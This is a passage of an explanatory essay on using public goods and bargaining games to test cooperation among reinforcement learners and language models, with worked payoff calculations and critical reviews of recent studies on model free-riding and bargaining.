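# Bargaining and public goods games as tests of cooperation between AI agents, with unequal and noisy payoffs

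## The two games and what each one tests

Public goods games and bargaining games are small, artificial situations that economists use to study cooperation between people. AI researchers now have programs play them to find out whether the programs cooperate. In a public goods game, each member of a group can pay into a common pot that benefits everyone, but would do better by letting the others pay. In a bargaining game, both sides gain if they reach a deal, but each prefers a different one.

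A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the actions open to each of them, and a rule that assigns every player a number, called a payoff, for each combination of actions. The payoff may stand for money, points or anything else the player wants more of. Games are useful for testing because all of these are explicit. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, point out that a few rules can represent many real situations, and that theory provides a benchmark for measuring play. Testers can also change the payoffs, which makes a language model less likely to be reciting a textbook case from its training data.

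The players here are learning agents, meaning programs whose behaviour comes from training. Some are reinforcement learners, which train on the game itself by trial and error. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, describe the standard method, Q-learning. The program keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each situation s and action a, which estimates the reward that the action will bring in the long run. Usually it takes the action with the highest entry, and occasionally it picks one at random so as to keep sampling the alternatives. After each round it revises the entry for what it just did:

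Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [reward + γ · (highest entry in the next situation)]

The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future payoffs count. With α = 0.1, γ = 0 and an entry that starts at 0, a payoff of 7 moves the entry to 0.7. The rule does not include the other players or their payoffs. If an agent gets a high payoff from keeping its coins, its entry for keeping them goes up.

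In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues described the payoffs in sentences, added a record of the earlier rounds and a question about the next move, and sent the whole text to the model each round. They called the options F and J because a label such as "cooperate" might steer the answer. The model is already trained and its parameters stay fixed during play, so it can adjust to a partner only by reading the record. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) uses the same scheme for groups of three, with worked payoff examples and every player's past moves in the prompt.

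### The public goods game

Each of n players starts with an endowment, say some coins, and decides how much of it to put in the pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a number f, the multiplication factor, and splits the result equally among all n players, including any who put in nothing. Player i ends up with

u_i = (f/n) · (sum of all contributions) + (what i keeps)

*Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) uses a simplified version in which two players have 4 coins each and contribute all or nothing. With f = 1.5, if both contribute, the pot of 8 becomes 12 and each gets 6. If only one contributes, the pot of 4 becomes 6 and each gets 3, so the contributor finishes with 3 and the other player, who kept its 4 coins, finishes with 7. If neither contributes, each keeps its 4. In the table, X's payoff comes first.

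| f = 1.5 | Y contributes | Y keeps |
|---|---|---|
| X contributes | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| X keeps | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

If Y contributes, X gets 7 by keeping and 6 by contributing. If Y keeps, X gets 4 by keeping and 3 by contributing. Keeping is better either way, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning an action that serves a player best whatever the others do. Y faces the same numbers, so both keep, and the outcome is (4, 4). That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own action.

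The (4, 4) outcome is also wasteful, since both players would prefer (6, 6). An outcome is Pareto-optimal when no player can do better without another doing worse, so (6, 6) is Pareto-optimal but (4, 4) is not. The two lopsided outcomes are also Pareto-optimal, but they total 10 coins instead of the 12 from mutual contribution, and they leave the contributor with only 3. Free-riding means taking a share of the pot while contributing little or nothing to it. With two players and f between 1 and 2, the game is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose to cooperate or defect and each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does.

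How much of this depends on f? Follow a single coin. When player i contributes it, f/n of a coin comes back to i, a net gain of f/n − 1. The group as a whole gains f − 1. Whether those two quantities are positive or negative settles what kind of game the players are in. Orzan and colleagues tabulate the two-player case for several values of f, and three of them show the pattern (where only one player contributes, the contributor's payoff comes first):

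| f | Both contribute | One contributes | Neither | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2, 2 | 1, 5 | 4, 4 | competitive |
| 1.5 | 6, 6 | 3, 7 | 4, 4 | mixed-motive |
| 3.5 | 14, 14 | 7, 11 | 4, 4 | fully cooperative |

When the multiplier f is below 1, contributing shrinks the total payoff. One player can gain only at the other's expense, and keeping everything is best for both the individual and the group. When f is between 1 and n, contributing raises the total but lowers the contributor's own payoff. Nearly all work on public goods stays in this mixed-motive range, where the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. When f is above n, a player gets back more than each coin it contributes, so contributing is the dominant strategy. A free-rider still finishes ahead of a partner who contributes, 11 to 7, but it would have earned 14 by contributing too, so only an agent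 that cared about beating its partner would hold back.

At the lower boundary, f = 1, contributing moves coins between players without creating any, and at the upper boundary, f = n, a contributor gets back exactly what it gave.

Notation varies between papers. Zheng and colleagues write r for f and subtract the contribution instead of adding what the player keeps, which lowers every payoff by the endowment without changing the incentives. Economists often report f/n, which they call the "marginal per capita return". Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on four-player games with returns of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. On the usual definition, these are equivalent to f = 3.2, 2 and 1.2, all in the mixed-motive range. His supplement, however, describes the pot as multiplied by the return and then shared. Read literally,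 that would describe a different game, with f below 1 and contributing a loss for everybody. That can't be what he intends, since he gives full contribution as the social optimum.

An equilibrium is a benchmark for players' behaviour, but they may not follow it. In theory, selfish players in the mixed-motive range contribute nothing, but people in such experiments contribute 37.7 per cent of their endowments on average, according to a meta-analysis that Affonso cites.

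### Bargaining problems

The standard small example goes by the name of Bach or Stravinsky; the older literature calls it Battle of the Sexes. Two players want to go to a concert together. One prefers Bach, the other Stravinsky, and neither gets anything out of going alone. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, use these payoffs:

| | Y picks Bach | Y picks Stravinsky |
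|---|---|---|
| X picks Bach | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| X picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Neither player has a dominant strategy, because each player's best choice depends on what the other does. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria and Pareto-optimal, but X prefers the first and Y the second. This makes the game a bargaining problem, which Stastny and colleagues define as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the players' preferences conflict. If both matching outcomes had payoffs of (1, 1), the players would still need to coordinate, but their preferences would not conflict.

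In a third equilibrium, each player picks its own favourite with probability 3/5. The two then match only 48 per cent of the time and average 1.2 each, while even a player who gives way completely gets 2. Both players therefore do worse when neither settles, but each has a reason to hope that the other will settle first.

In this symmetric version, the players can choose between the deals by flipping a fair coin that both can see, which gives each of them 2.5 on average. Stastny and colleagues also use an asymmetric version with deals worth (4, 1) and (2, 2). The first has the larger total and the second pays both players equally, so two reasonable parties might disagree about which is fair.

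### Four games under one name

AI researchers apply the word "bargaining" to several different games, and a result from one doesn't automatically carry over to another.

The simplest form is the choice between unequal equilibria just described, which need not be presented as a matrix. *VS-Bench* (2025) places the same conflict on a five-by-five grid, where a red and a blue player score only when both stand on blocks of the same colour. The player whose colour it is gets 2 points and the other gets 1. The Nash demand game, which Affonso includes in his battery, allows many more divisions. Two players simultaneously name a share of 100 tokens, and each receives that share if the demands total 100 or less. Otherwise, both get nothing. Every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100 is an equilibrium, since a player who asks for more gets nothing and one who asks for less gives up tokens.

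In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a split of 100 tokens and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about tokens should accept even one, so a proposer who expects this should offer only one. People typically offer 40 to 50. The game gives some evidence of which offers a responder will refuse and which ones the proposer expects the responder to refuse, but the responder can't make a counteroffer.

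Alternating offers allow exactly that. Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024), in *GLEE*, build their version on a 1982 model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. Alice proposes a division of a sum of money. If Bob refuses, he makes the next proposal, and so on, but each round of delay shrinks the value of the money to Alice by a factor δ_A and to Bob by δ_B. When both know these factors and the game has no fixed end, perfectly rational players agree at once, and Alice's share is

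(1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A · δ_B)

With both discount factors at 0.9, Alice gets about 53 per cent. Bob accepts the remaining 47 per cent because, if he refused, he could get 53 per cent one round later, when it would be worth only nine tenths as much. If Bob is less patient, with a factor of 0.8, Alice's share rises to about 71 per cent. Bargaining power in this game comes from patience, which has no effect in the ultimatum game because there is only one round.

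In price haggling, a seller and a buyer negotiate over a single item, which the seller values at V_A and the buyer at V_B. If they trade at price p, the seller gains p − V_A and the buyer gains V_B − p. If they don't trade, both gain nothing. In the version that Shapira and colleagues use, delay doesn't reduce either player's gain. If the seller values the item at 80 and the buyer at 120, they have 40 to divide. If the seller values it at 120 and the buyer at 80, no price benefits both, so walking away is the correct result. The number of deals would therefore be a bad measure of skill at haggling, whereas in the other three games a breakdown always wastes something. Shapira and colleagues reserve "bargaining" for dividing money and call haggling "negotiation", but note that economists often use the two words interchangeably.

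### Why one test can't replace the other

Cooperation in a public goods game usually breaks down because someone gains by free-riding, though everyone would recognise the same outcome as cooperative. When players fail to coordinate in Bach or Stravinsky, both get 0, even though both may have been willing to cooperate on their own terms. Neither action in that game can be labelled "cooperate". A program that always contributed would do its part in any public goods game, but generosity alone isn't enough in Bach or Stravinsky, because if each player picks the other's favourite, they end up at different concerts.

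Experiments partly support this. Stastny and colleagues trained reinforcement learners with methods designed to produce cooperation, then paired programs from separate training runs (cross-play). The paired programs cooperated in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. They did markedly worse in a repeated, asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, where different runs had learned to cooperate on different deals. They did worst when their training had aimed at different welfare functions (rules for scoring an outcome for the group as a whole).

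For language models the evidence is more mixed, and much of it concerns old systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, describes models as surprisingly cooperative in the Prisoner's Dilemma but reports the reverse in coordination games. The second claim rests on the 2023 version of GPT-4. In repeated games of Bach or Stravinsky, Akata and colleagues paired it with a simple program that alternated between the two options, as people tend to do. GPT-4 kept choosing the option that gave it more points, even though it could correctly predict the alternation from round 5 when asked. It began to alternate only when it had to state a prediction before each move. The same model scored well in the Prisoner's Dilemma family of games, but largely by defecting, so it was selfish in both kinds of game.

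More recent work finds the same split elsewhere. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) has copies of one model play each other once, without communication. Several models beat the Nash equilibrium benchmark in most two-player games, but the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, fell short in Battle of the Sexes, probably because identical reasoning helps two copies only when the same answer suits them both. Communication doesn't always help either. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), messages consistently helped models coordinate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but GPT-4o coordinated better without them in Battle of the Sexes, though the experimenters ran fewer trials of that game to save on computing costs.

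Affonso offers the broadest comparison. Cooperation rates across his 25 models ran from 1.5 to 71.5 per cent, yet the share that models demanded in bargaining stayed between 0.32 and 0.51 and was unrelated to how cooperative they were. If that holds up, whether a model contributes is a poor guide to how hard it will push for its share. I would not rely on this result too heavily, because it comes from a single-author preprint, the model-against-model games cover only 16 mostly cheaper models, and the stronger models played against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

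Whether a model passes also depends on the researchers' scoring rule. Huang and colleagues score play by how close it is to equilibrium, so a model that contributes generously in their public goods test gets a low score.

### What a tester can change

Both families have numbers that an experimenter can alter one at a time. Shapira and colleagues reached 1,320 different configurations, across bargaining, haggling and a game of persuasion, by combining a handful of values for each setting. The settings that matter most for cooperation are these:

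- Endowments fix what each player has to give; Orzan and colleagues keep them equal, but nothing in the payoff formula requires it.
- Returns are the multiplication factor in a public goods game and the worth of each deal in a bargaining game, and they can differ between players who take the same action.
- Noise can distort what an agent hears about the payoffs, as when Orzan and colleagues add random error to the f that each player observes, or it can vary the payoff that the agent actually receives.
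- Who knows what is a setting of its own: Shapira and colleagues tell the two sides each other's discount factor or valuation in some games and withhold it in others.
- The number of rounds matters together with whether the players know it, because a known last round invites free-riding there, and the same logic then works backwards to the first, while an open-ended game lets players make their cooperation depend on what others did before.

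## Free-riding when players are equal and payoffs are known

The simplest public goods game gives every player the same endowment and the same return, and everyone knows both. In a single round, theory predicts that nobody contributes if the multiplier f is between 1 and the number of players n. Repetition can change that, because a player who free-rides in one round may lose the others' contributions in later rounds. This simple case provides the baseline for testing whether inequality or noise makes agents cooperate less.

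### How patient the players must be

Suppose every player uses a grim trigger strategy, contributing the whole endowment until somebody fails to, then keeping everything in every later round. Let the endowment be 1, and let a payoff one round later be worth δ times as much as the same payoff now. The discount factor δ can represent impatience or the chance that another round will take place.

While everyone contributes, each player gets f per round. A player who keeps its endowment while the other n − 1 contribute gets 1 + f(n − 1)/n in that round. After that nobody contributes, so it gets 1 per round. Since a payoff of x in every round from now on is worth x/(1 − δ) in total, contributing is at least as good as free-riding when

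f/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + f(n − 1)/n + δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ leaves

δ ≥ (n − f) / (f(n − 1))

In the two-player game with 4 coins each and f = 1.5, the threshold is 0.5/1.5, or one third. Free-riding brings 7 coins instead of 6, a gain of 1, but only once. In every later round the free-rider gets 4 instead of 6, a loss of 2. At δ = 1/3 these losses are worth 2 · (1/3 + 1/9 + 1/27 + …) = 1, which cancels the gain.

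The effect of group size on the threshold depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. If f stays at 1.5 while the group grows, the threshold rises from one third towards two thirds, because each contributor gets back a smaller share of its own coins. If f/n stays fixed, the threshold falls as the group grows, because a free-rider stands to lose the contributions of more players.

Full contribution is possible when the condition is met, but not necessarily likely, because contributing nothing in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the players are. Under the grim trigger, a single mistake by one player ends cooperation for the whole group. The strategy also needs an open-ended game, because a known last round removes the threat of punishment.

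### Why Q-learners usually stop contributing

The simplest Q-learner has γ = 0 and no memory of the last round, so it has only two entries, one for contributing and one for keeping. If its partner contributes a fraction p of the time, contributing earns 3 + 3p on average and keeping earns 4 + 3p, so a learner that samples both actions often enough ends up with a higher entry for keeping.

In practice the learner samples the two actions unequally, because it mostly repeats whichever has the higher entry. Suppose X and Y are both contributing. X's entry for contributing has settled near 6, and its entry for keeping is still 0, so X keeps its coins only when it picks at random. Each time it keeps them, it gets 7, and with α = 0.1 the entry for keeping moves a tenth of the way towards 7. After 19 such rounds the entry passes 6, and X switches to keeping. If X picks at random in one round out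 of a hundred, and half of those picks are "keep", this takes about 3,800 rounds.

Y now gets 3 for contributing, so its entry for contributing falls until it is below its entry for keeping. Once both players keep, each gets 4, and their entries for keeping fall too. By then, X's entry for contributing is out of date and still near 6, so X soon tries contributing again. If Y also starts contributing again at about the same time, they may return to 6 coins each for a while. If Y doesn't, X gets 3 and its entry for contributing falls.

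Random picks push both players toward keeping. When both contribute, a player who randomly keeps gets 7 instead of 6, and so learns to keep. When both keep, a player who randomly contributes gets 3 instead of 4, and so learns to go on keeping. The pair can move from keeping to contributing only if both contribute in the same round. With the exploration rate above, that happens by chance about once in 40,000 rounds, and it raises an entry of 3 only to 3.3.

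Some Q-learners do keep cooperating. Zheng and colleagues review a study of two Q-learners in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, a lone defector gets 1.2 and a lone cooperator gets −0.2. (This is a two-player public goods game with f of about 1.71, on a different scale.) Cooperation was high when α was low and γ was high, so that the learners gave weight to both past experience and future payoffs. When both α and γ were low, some cooperation survived, perhaps because Q-table entries that change slowly stay out of date for longer. At other settings, both learners defected. Near the borders between these regions, one learner got visibly more than the other, although the game was the same for both.

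Suppose X remembers what both players did last round, γ is 0.9, and Y would respond to a free-ride by keeping forever. After a round of mutual contribution, X's Q-value for contributing approaches 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60, and its Q-value for keeping approaches 7 + 0.9 · 40 = 43. The two would be equal at the threshold, γ = 1/3, because Q-learning with a memory makes the same comparison as the derivation above.

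But Y has no such threat at the start and has to learn one by the same trial and error. According to Zheng and colleagues, the pairs that succeed arrive at "win-stay, lose-shift", which means repeating the last action if its payoff was high and switching if it was low. Against a partner who plays this way, a free-rider gets 7, then both keep for one round and get 4, then both contribute again. The punishment lasts only one round, so γ must be at least 1/2 instead of 1/3. But a random "keep" disrupts cooperation for two rounds instead of forever.

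This only works if the learner can observe its partner. Zheng and colleagues note that in most studies of Q-learning in public goods games, agents choose based only on their own past actions. When agents on a grid can also observe their neighbours, they start to cooperate at lower values of f/n than players who copy successful neighbours. Neural-network versions of the method can also cooperate. In one case they reached a cooperation rate of 0.78 at f = 1.5 (see the section on noisy payoffs).

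### Exploration and harsh payoffs

Random actions slowly undermine cooperation between two learners that use Q-tables. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) studies their effect on 900 agents that learn together on a 30-by-30 grid with wraparound edges. In each step, every agent chooses one action, plays it in a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of its four neighbours, and gets the average payoff. All the agents share a single neural network instead of using Q-tables. The network takes as input the last actions of an agent and its four neighbours, and it trains on the pooled experience of all the agents.

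Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. A lone defector gets 1 + D and a lone cooperator gets −D, so a larger D makes the game harsher. Subtracting the endowment from every payoff and rescaling turns the two-player public goods game into this form, with D = (2 − f)/(2(f − 1)). Weng and Lee tested D from 0.10 to 0.40, which corresponds to f from about 1.83 down to 1.56. The running example with f = 1.5 has D = 0.5, which would be slightly harsher than any game they tested.

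A "temperature" setting controls how much the agents explore. At a high temperature they choose almost at random, and at a low one they nearly always take the action with the higher estimated value. Weng and Lee varied the temperature during the 95,000 training steps. They then switched learning off and measured cooperation over another 5,000 steps, with the same low temperature in every condition. Any difference in cooperation must therefore come from what the network learned, not from random moves during the test.

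Averaged over 30 runs per setting, cooperation fell as exploration rose and as the game became harsher (higher D). With little exploration, cooperation survived even in the harsher games, but as exploration increased, it dropped below Weng and Lee's cut-off of 55 per cent at smaller and smaller values of D. Impatience can't explain this, because they set the discount factor γ at 0.99, and a grim trigger at D = 0.40 needs only about 0.29.

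The network's two value estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting, moved closer together as exploration increased, until they were almost equal. At the temperature used in the test, an agent chooses the higher-valued action 73 per cent of the time when the gap is 0.1, and chooses at random when the gap is zero. Weng and Lee themselves call this indifference. Part of the "collapse" may therefore be indecision rather than a learned preference for free-riding, especially as a cut-off of 55 per cent is close to the 50 per cent expected from random choice. Still, their plots of the network's internal activity also show defection taking over.

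Weng and Lee blame the shared network, and they test this in two ways. First, they randomly split the agents into ten groups, each with its own network. Cooperation then became less sensitive to heavy exploration, but it was so much lower to begin with that they had to move the cut-off from 55 to 15 per cent. It is therefore hard to call splitting the network a remedy.

In the other, more convincing test, Weng and Lee added two inputs to the shared network: the current temperature and how far training had progressed. Cooperation then held steady, and even rose slightly, as exploration increased. Either input alone helped over only part of the range. A plausible reason is that the same pattern of neighbours can reflect settled cooperation at one stage of training and temporary noise at another. The payoffs were unchanged, so incentives alone can't have caused the earlier failure.

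Cooperation also depends on who plays with whom. In a "small-world" network, where some links connect distant agents, cooperation was low at every level of exploration. Weng and Lee write in their abstract that random networks eliminate cooperation, but in their results a random network with four neighbours per agent behaves almost exactly like the grid.

### What people do

People cooperate more than the one-round analysis predicts but less than a successful grim trigger would sustain. In laboratory public goods games, contributions start fairly high and then decline over the rounds, according to the literature summary in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025). In Prisoner's Dilemmas with a known last round, Affonso puts human cooperation in that round at 10 to 20 per cent. Contributions don't always decline this way. In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues,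 people could choose to join a group whose members could punish and reward each other, and contributions averaged 18.3 tokens out of 20.

### Seven copies of a language model

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave language models that same choice. Seven agents running on the same model play 15 rounds. In each round, an agent picks one of two groups, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenters multiply each group's pot by 1.6 and share it among that group's members. In only one of the groups, an agent can then pay 1 token either to give another member 1 token or to take 3 away. The agents can't talk, and their labels change every round, so no agent can build a reputation.

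In this variant of the public goods game, the choice of group affects both punishment and the return on contributions. If all seven agents join the same group, each contributed token returns 0.23 tokens to its contributor. In a group of two, it returns 0.80. An agent alone in its group gets back 1.6 tokens for each one it contributes, so it faces no dilemma.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025. Four are conventional, and the others are OpenAI reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues count a contribution of 5 tokens or fewer as free-riding.

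| Model | Type | Mean contribution (of 20) | Free-riding | Chose the group with sanctions | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | conventional | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 5 |
| GPT-4o mini | conventional | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | conventional | 14.3 | 0% | 98.5% | 5 |
| GPT-4o | conventional | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort | reasoning | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 1 |
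| o3-mini, medium effort | reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | reasoning | 9.3 | 7.2% | 42.9% | 5 |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 1 |
| o1-mini | reasoning | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 5 |

Every conventional model contributed more on average than every reasoning model. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues sort the trajectories into four patterns. The conventional models were "increasingly cooperative". The o1-mini groups were "increasingly defecting", as they left the group that had sanctions and ended up contributing nothing. At low and medium effort, o3-mini showed "no change", and its contributions stayed near 10 tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini were "unstable", swinging between contributing and free-riding, but each had a single run, so this category is based on two games.

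Five runs with seven agents each provide five independent observations rather than 35, because the agents in a game react to each other. If each agent tends to match what the others contributed in the previous round, slightly low contributions in the first round can lower what all seven contribute later.

High contributions also don't always mean high earnings. Each agent earns 52 tokens per round if everyone contributes everything and nobody uses sanctions, and 40 if everyone free-rides. At high effort, o3-mini contributed more than at low effort but earned only 37 tokens, less than if everyone had free-ridden. Punishment is a likely reason, since each use destroys 4 tokens. Three of the four conventional models hardly ever punished, and GPT-4o mini punished once for every two rewards, whereas people in the 2006 experiment punished more than they rewarded. The CoopEval benchmark tests remedies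 other than sanctions, such as reputation and contracts.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues varied the multiplier f for the two most extreme models, Llama and o1-mini. With all seven agents in one group, the grim-trigger threshold falls from 0.81 at f = 1.2 to 0.56 at f = 1.6 and 0.30 at f = 2.5, so cooperation should become easier to sustain as f rises. Llama contributed 18.7, 18.7 and 18.8 tokens at these three multipliers, while o1-mini contributed 4.0, 5.4 and 1.4. o1-mini therefore contributed least when contributing was most worthwhile, though the drop may be chance because each changed setting was run only once. Neither model shows any sign of responding to the incentive, so it is doubtful that Llama's contributions reflect a judgement about when cooperation is worthwhile.

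### Differences between providers and generations

More recent models vary even more. In Affonso's 2026 comparison, cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5 for GPT-4.1 Mini, 6.3 for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5 for GPT-5 Nano. Cooperation among Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 for Gemini 3. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40 per cent of the time, and its four larger models 69 to 72 per cent. OpenAI's larger models did not decline steadily. GPT-4.1 cooperated 53.7 per cent of the time, GPT-5.3 23.0 and GPT-5.4 48.4.

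These percentages pool ten games, of which three are public goods games and four are Prisoner's Dilemmas, so they aren't contribution rates in a public goods game. At Affonso's three returns of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the grim-trigger thresholds are 0.08, 0.33 and 0.78, so free-riding should be most tempting at 0.3. But he reports only the pooled rate for each model, so we can't tell whether a model contributes more when the return is higher.

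A pooled rate also depends on the opponents. Most of these models cooperate far more often after a partner has cooperated than after it has defected:

| Model | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In the last of 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
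| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

A model that behaves like this cooperates more when its opponents do, and Affonso's larger models, which faced only fixed strategies, didn't meet the same opponents as the smaller ones. In the rounds behind these figures, Opus 4.6's opponents had cooperated 72 per cent of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5's had cooperated 50 per cent of the time. Haiku cooperated 68.5 per cent of the time after cooperation and 5.1 per cent after defection. If both models had faced opponents who cooperated half the time, and had responded to them at the same rates, Opus would have cooperated about 49 per cent of the time and Haiku about 37. The gap would shrink from 32 points to 12. This correction is rough, because an opponent's behaviour depends partly on the model's own, but it suggests that much of the apparent jump between Anthropic's small and large models comes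 from the design of the experiment.

The same correction wouldn't improve GPT-5 Nano's result, because it defected almost regardless of what its partner did. OpenAI's other small models faced broadly the same opponents, so the decline within this group looks real.

Models with similar totals behaved differently in the last round. The prompts specified ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 per cent of the time in round 9 and never in round 10, which suggests that it had been cooperating for the sake of later rounds. GPT-4.1's cooperation rate fell almost as far, from 47 per cent to 1.5 per cent, while Opus 4.6's didn't fall. Affonso suggests that Opus 4.6 may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but concedes that it may not have taken into account that no rounds would follow.

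### Does stronger reasoning cause free-riding?

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude cautiously that better reasoning doesn't necessarily bring cooperation, but the title of their paper makes the stronger claim that reasoning turns models into free-riders. Their main comparison can't establish the stronger claim. All their reasoning models came from OpenAI, while the conventional ones came from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. The models also differ in size and training, and any of these differences could affect how much they contribute.

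Varying the amount of reasoning within one model is more informative. o3-mini's mean contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at low reasoning effort to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. The high-effort figure comes from a single run with many free-riders, which is too little evidence to conclude that reasoning increases contributions. But if more reasoning simply led to more free-riding, contributions would have fallen, and they did not.

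Affonso's data include two models with their "thinking" mode switched off and on, and a pair of related DeepSeek models:

| Pair | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.5% | 26.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 and R1 | 31.0% | 36.6% |

The differences for Claude and Gemini are well within the margin of error. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, cooperated slightly more than its conventional counterpart, V3, but they are separate models, not one model with thinking turned on or off. Affonso classes all his other models as non-thinking, which is questionable for GPT-5 Mini and Nano. OpenAI released both as reasoning models, and they have the lowest scores of all. Some reasoning models clearly free-ride, but the paired comparisons suggest that the cause is how the developer trained the particular model, not the extra thinking at the moment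 of choice.

The conventional models aren't reliably cooperative either. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 94 per cent of its tokens in the game with sanctions, the most of any model there. In Affonso's games it cooperated 19.9 per cent of the time, less than any of the three models he ran with thinking, and it cooperated more often after a partner had defected than after one had cooperated. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 72 per cent of its tokens in the game with sanctions but cooperated only 31 per cent of the time in Affonso's games. The games, opponents and scoring differ, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but a fixed tendency to cooperate should have produced more similar results.

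When a model like o1-mini free-rides, it may be working out the equilibrium of a single round, and its written explanations give some support to this. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the explanations into categories, and 36 per cent of those for o1-mini's contributions used Nash equilibrium or similar ideas, against 4 per cent among the increasingly cooperative models. However, a player who had solved the one-round game would contribute nothing from the start, and o1-mini's contributions declined over several rounds. In the example the researchers print, its explanation also refers to what the others had contributed and to the lack of sanctions. That looks more like a response to the history of the game. A written explanation also may not reflect what produced the choice.

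Alternatively, the model may recognise a textbook game and give the textbook answer. The prompt makes this easy because it opens with "You are participating in a public goods game". Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried another version that described a community project and asked how much to "invest". Free-riding by o1-mini fell from 69.3 to 45.7 per cent, while Llama barely changed. The researchers conclude that the wording made no important difference. That seems too quick when o1-mini's free-riding fell by a third, although the drop comes from one run. The new prompt also told the agents that their success depended on how well the group collaborated, which alone could have raised contributions. A later section discusses sensitivity to wording, which is a problem for all such tests.

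Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately left any goal out of their prompts, so the models weren't following an instruction to maximise their own payoffs. But the prompts report each agent's cumulative payoff, and the sample history includes its rank, so a model could easily assume that the aim is to earn the most. Even so, that aim wouldn't explain why some models contribute and others don't. The cooperative models justified 84.5 per cent of their contributions as a way to increase their payoffs. In one example, Llama contributes all 20 tokens and explains that larger project earnings will increase its own payoff. In a group of seven, each token it contributes returns only 0.23 to Llama, so contributing increases its payoff only if this attracts rewards or encourages the others to contribute later. Llama may be cooperating partly because it gets the sums wrong, and a model with better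 arithmetic would not have that reason to contribute.

Two further experiments would separate these explanations. The first would raise f above the group size and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. A model that calculates should then contribute everything, because it gets back more than it puts in, while a model that repeats the textbook answer should still free-ride. The highest multiplier that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tried was 2.5, far below their group size of seven. The second experiment would tell the same model to maximise its own payoff in some games and the group's in others. Affonso planned to vary the goal like this but never did so at scale.

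## Public goods games with unequal players

Equal players all need the same patience to keep contributing. When players are unequal, some can gain much more from free-riding than others, and full contribution lasts only if the most tempted player is patient enough. Some kinds of inequality make full contribution harder to sustain, and others make it easier.

### Four ways to be unequal

Each player i has an endowment e_i, a multiplier f_i that applies to its own contributions, and a share q_i of the pot. If player j contributes c_j, player i ends up with

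u_i = q_i · (f_1·c_1 + … + f_n·c_n) + (e_i − c_i)

The standard game gives everyone the same endowment, the same multiplier f and a share of 1/n. An experimenter can change any of these for one player alone:

- With a larger endowment, a player has more to contribute and more to keep.
- With a larger multiplier, a player is more productive, because each coin it contributes adds more to the pot.
- With a larger share, a player gets more of whatever is in the pot, whoever put it there.

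Players can also differ in their power to affect others, for example if one can exclude its rivals from the game more easily than they can exclude it. The formula has no term for this, so experimenters study it in games with more complex rules.

When player i contributes a coin, i gets back q_i·f_i and the whole group gets f_i, provided the shares add up to 1. Player i faces a dilemma when its own return is below 1 and the group's return is above 1:

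q_i · f_i < 1 < f_i

With equal shares, this means every f_i must lie between 1 and n. Endowments don't appear in the condition, so changing them never removes the temptation to free-ride in a single round, but changing the shares can. With two players and f = 1.5, a player with 70 per cent of the pot gets back 1.05 coins for each one it contributes, so it contributes out of self-interest. The other player gets back only 0.45. For both to face a dilemma, each share must be between one third and two thirds.

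### How much patience unequal players need

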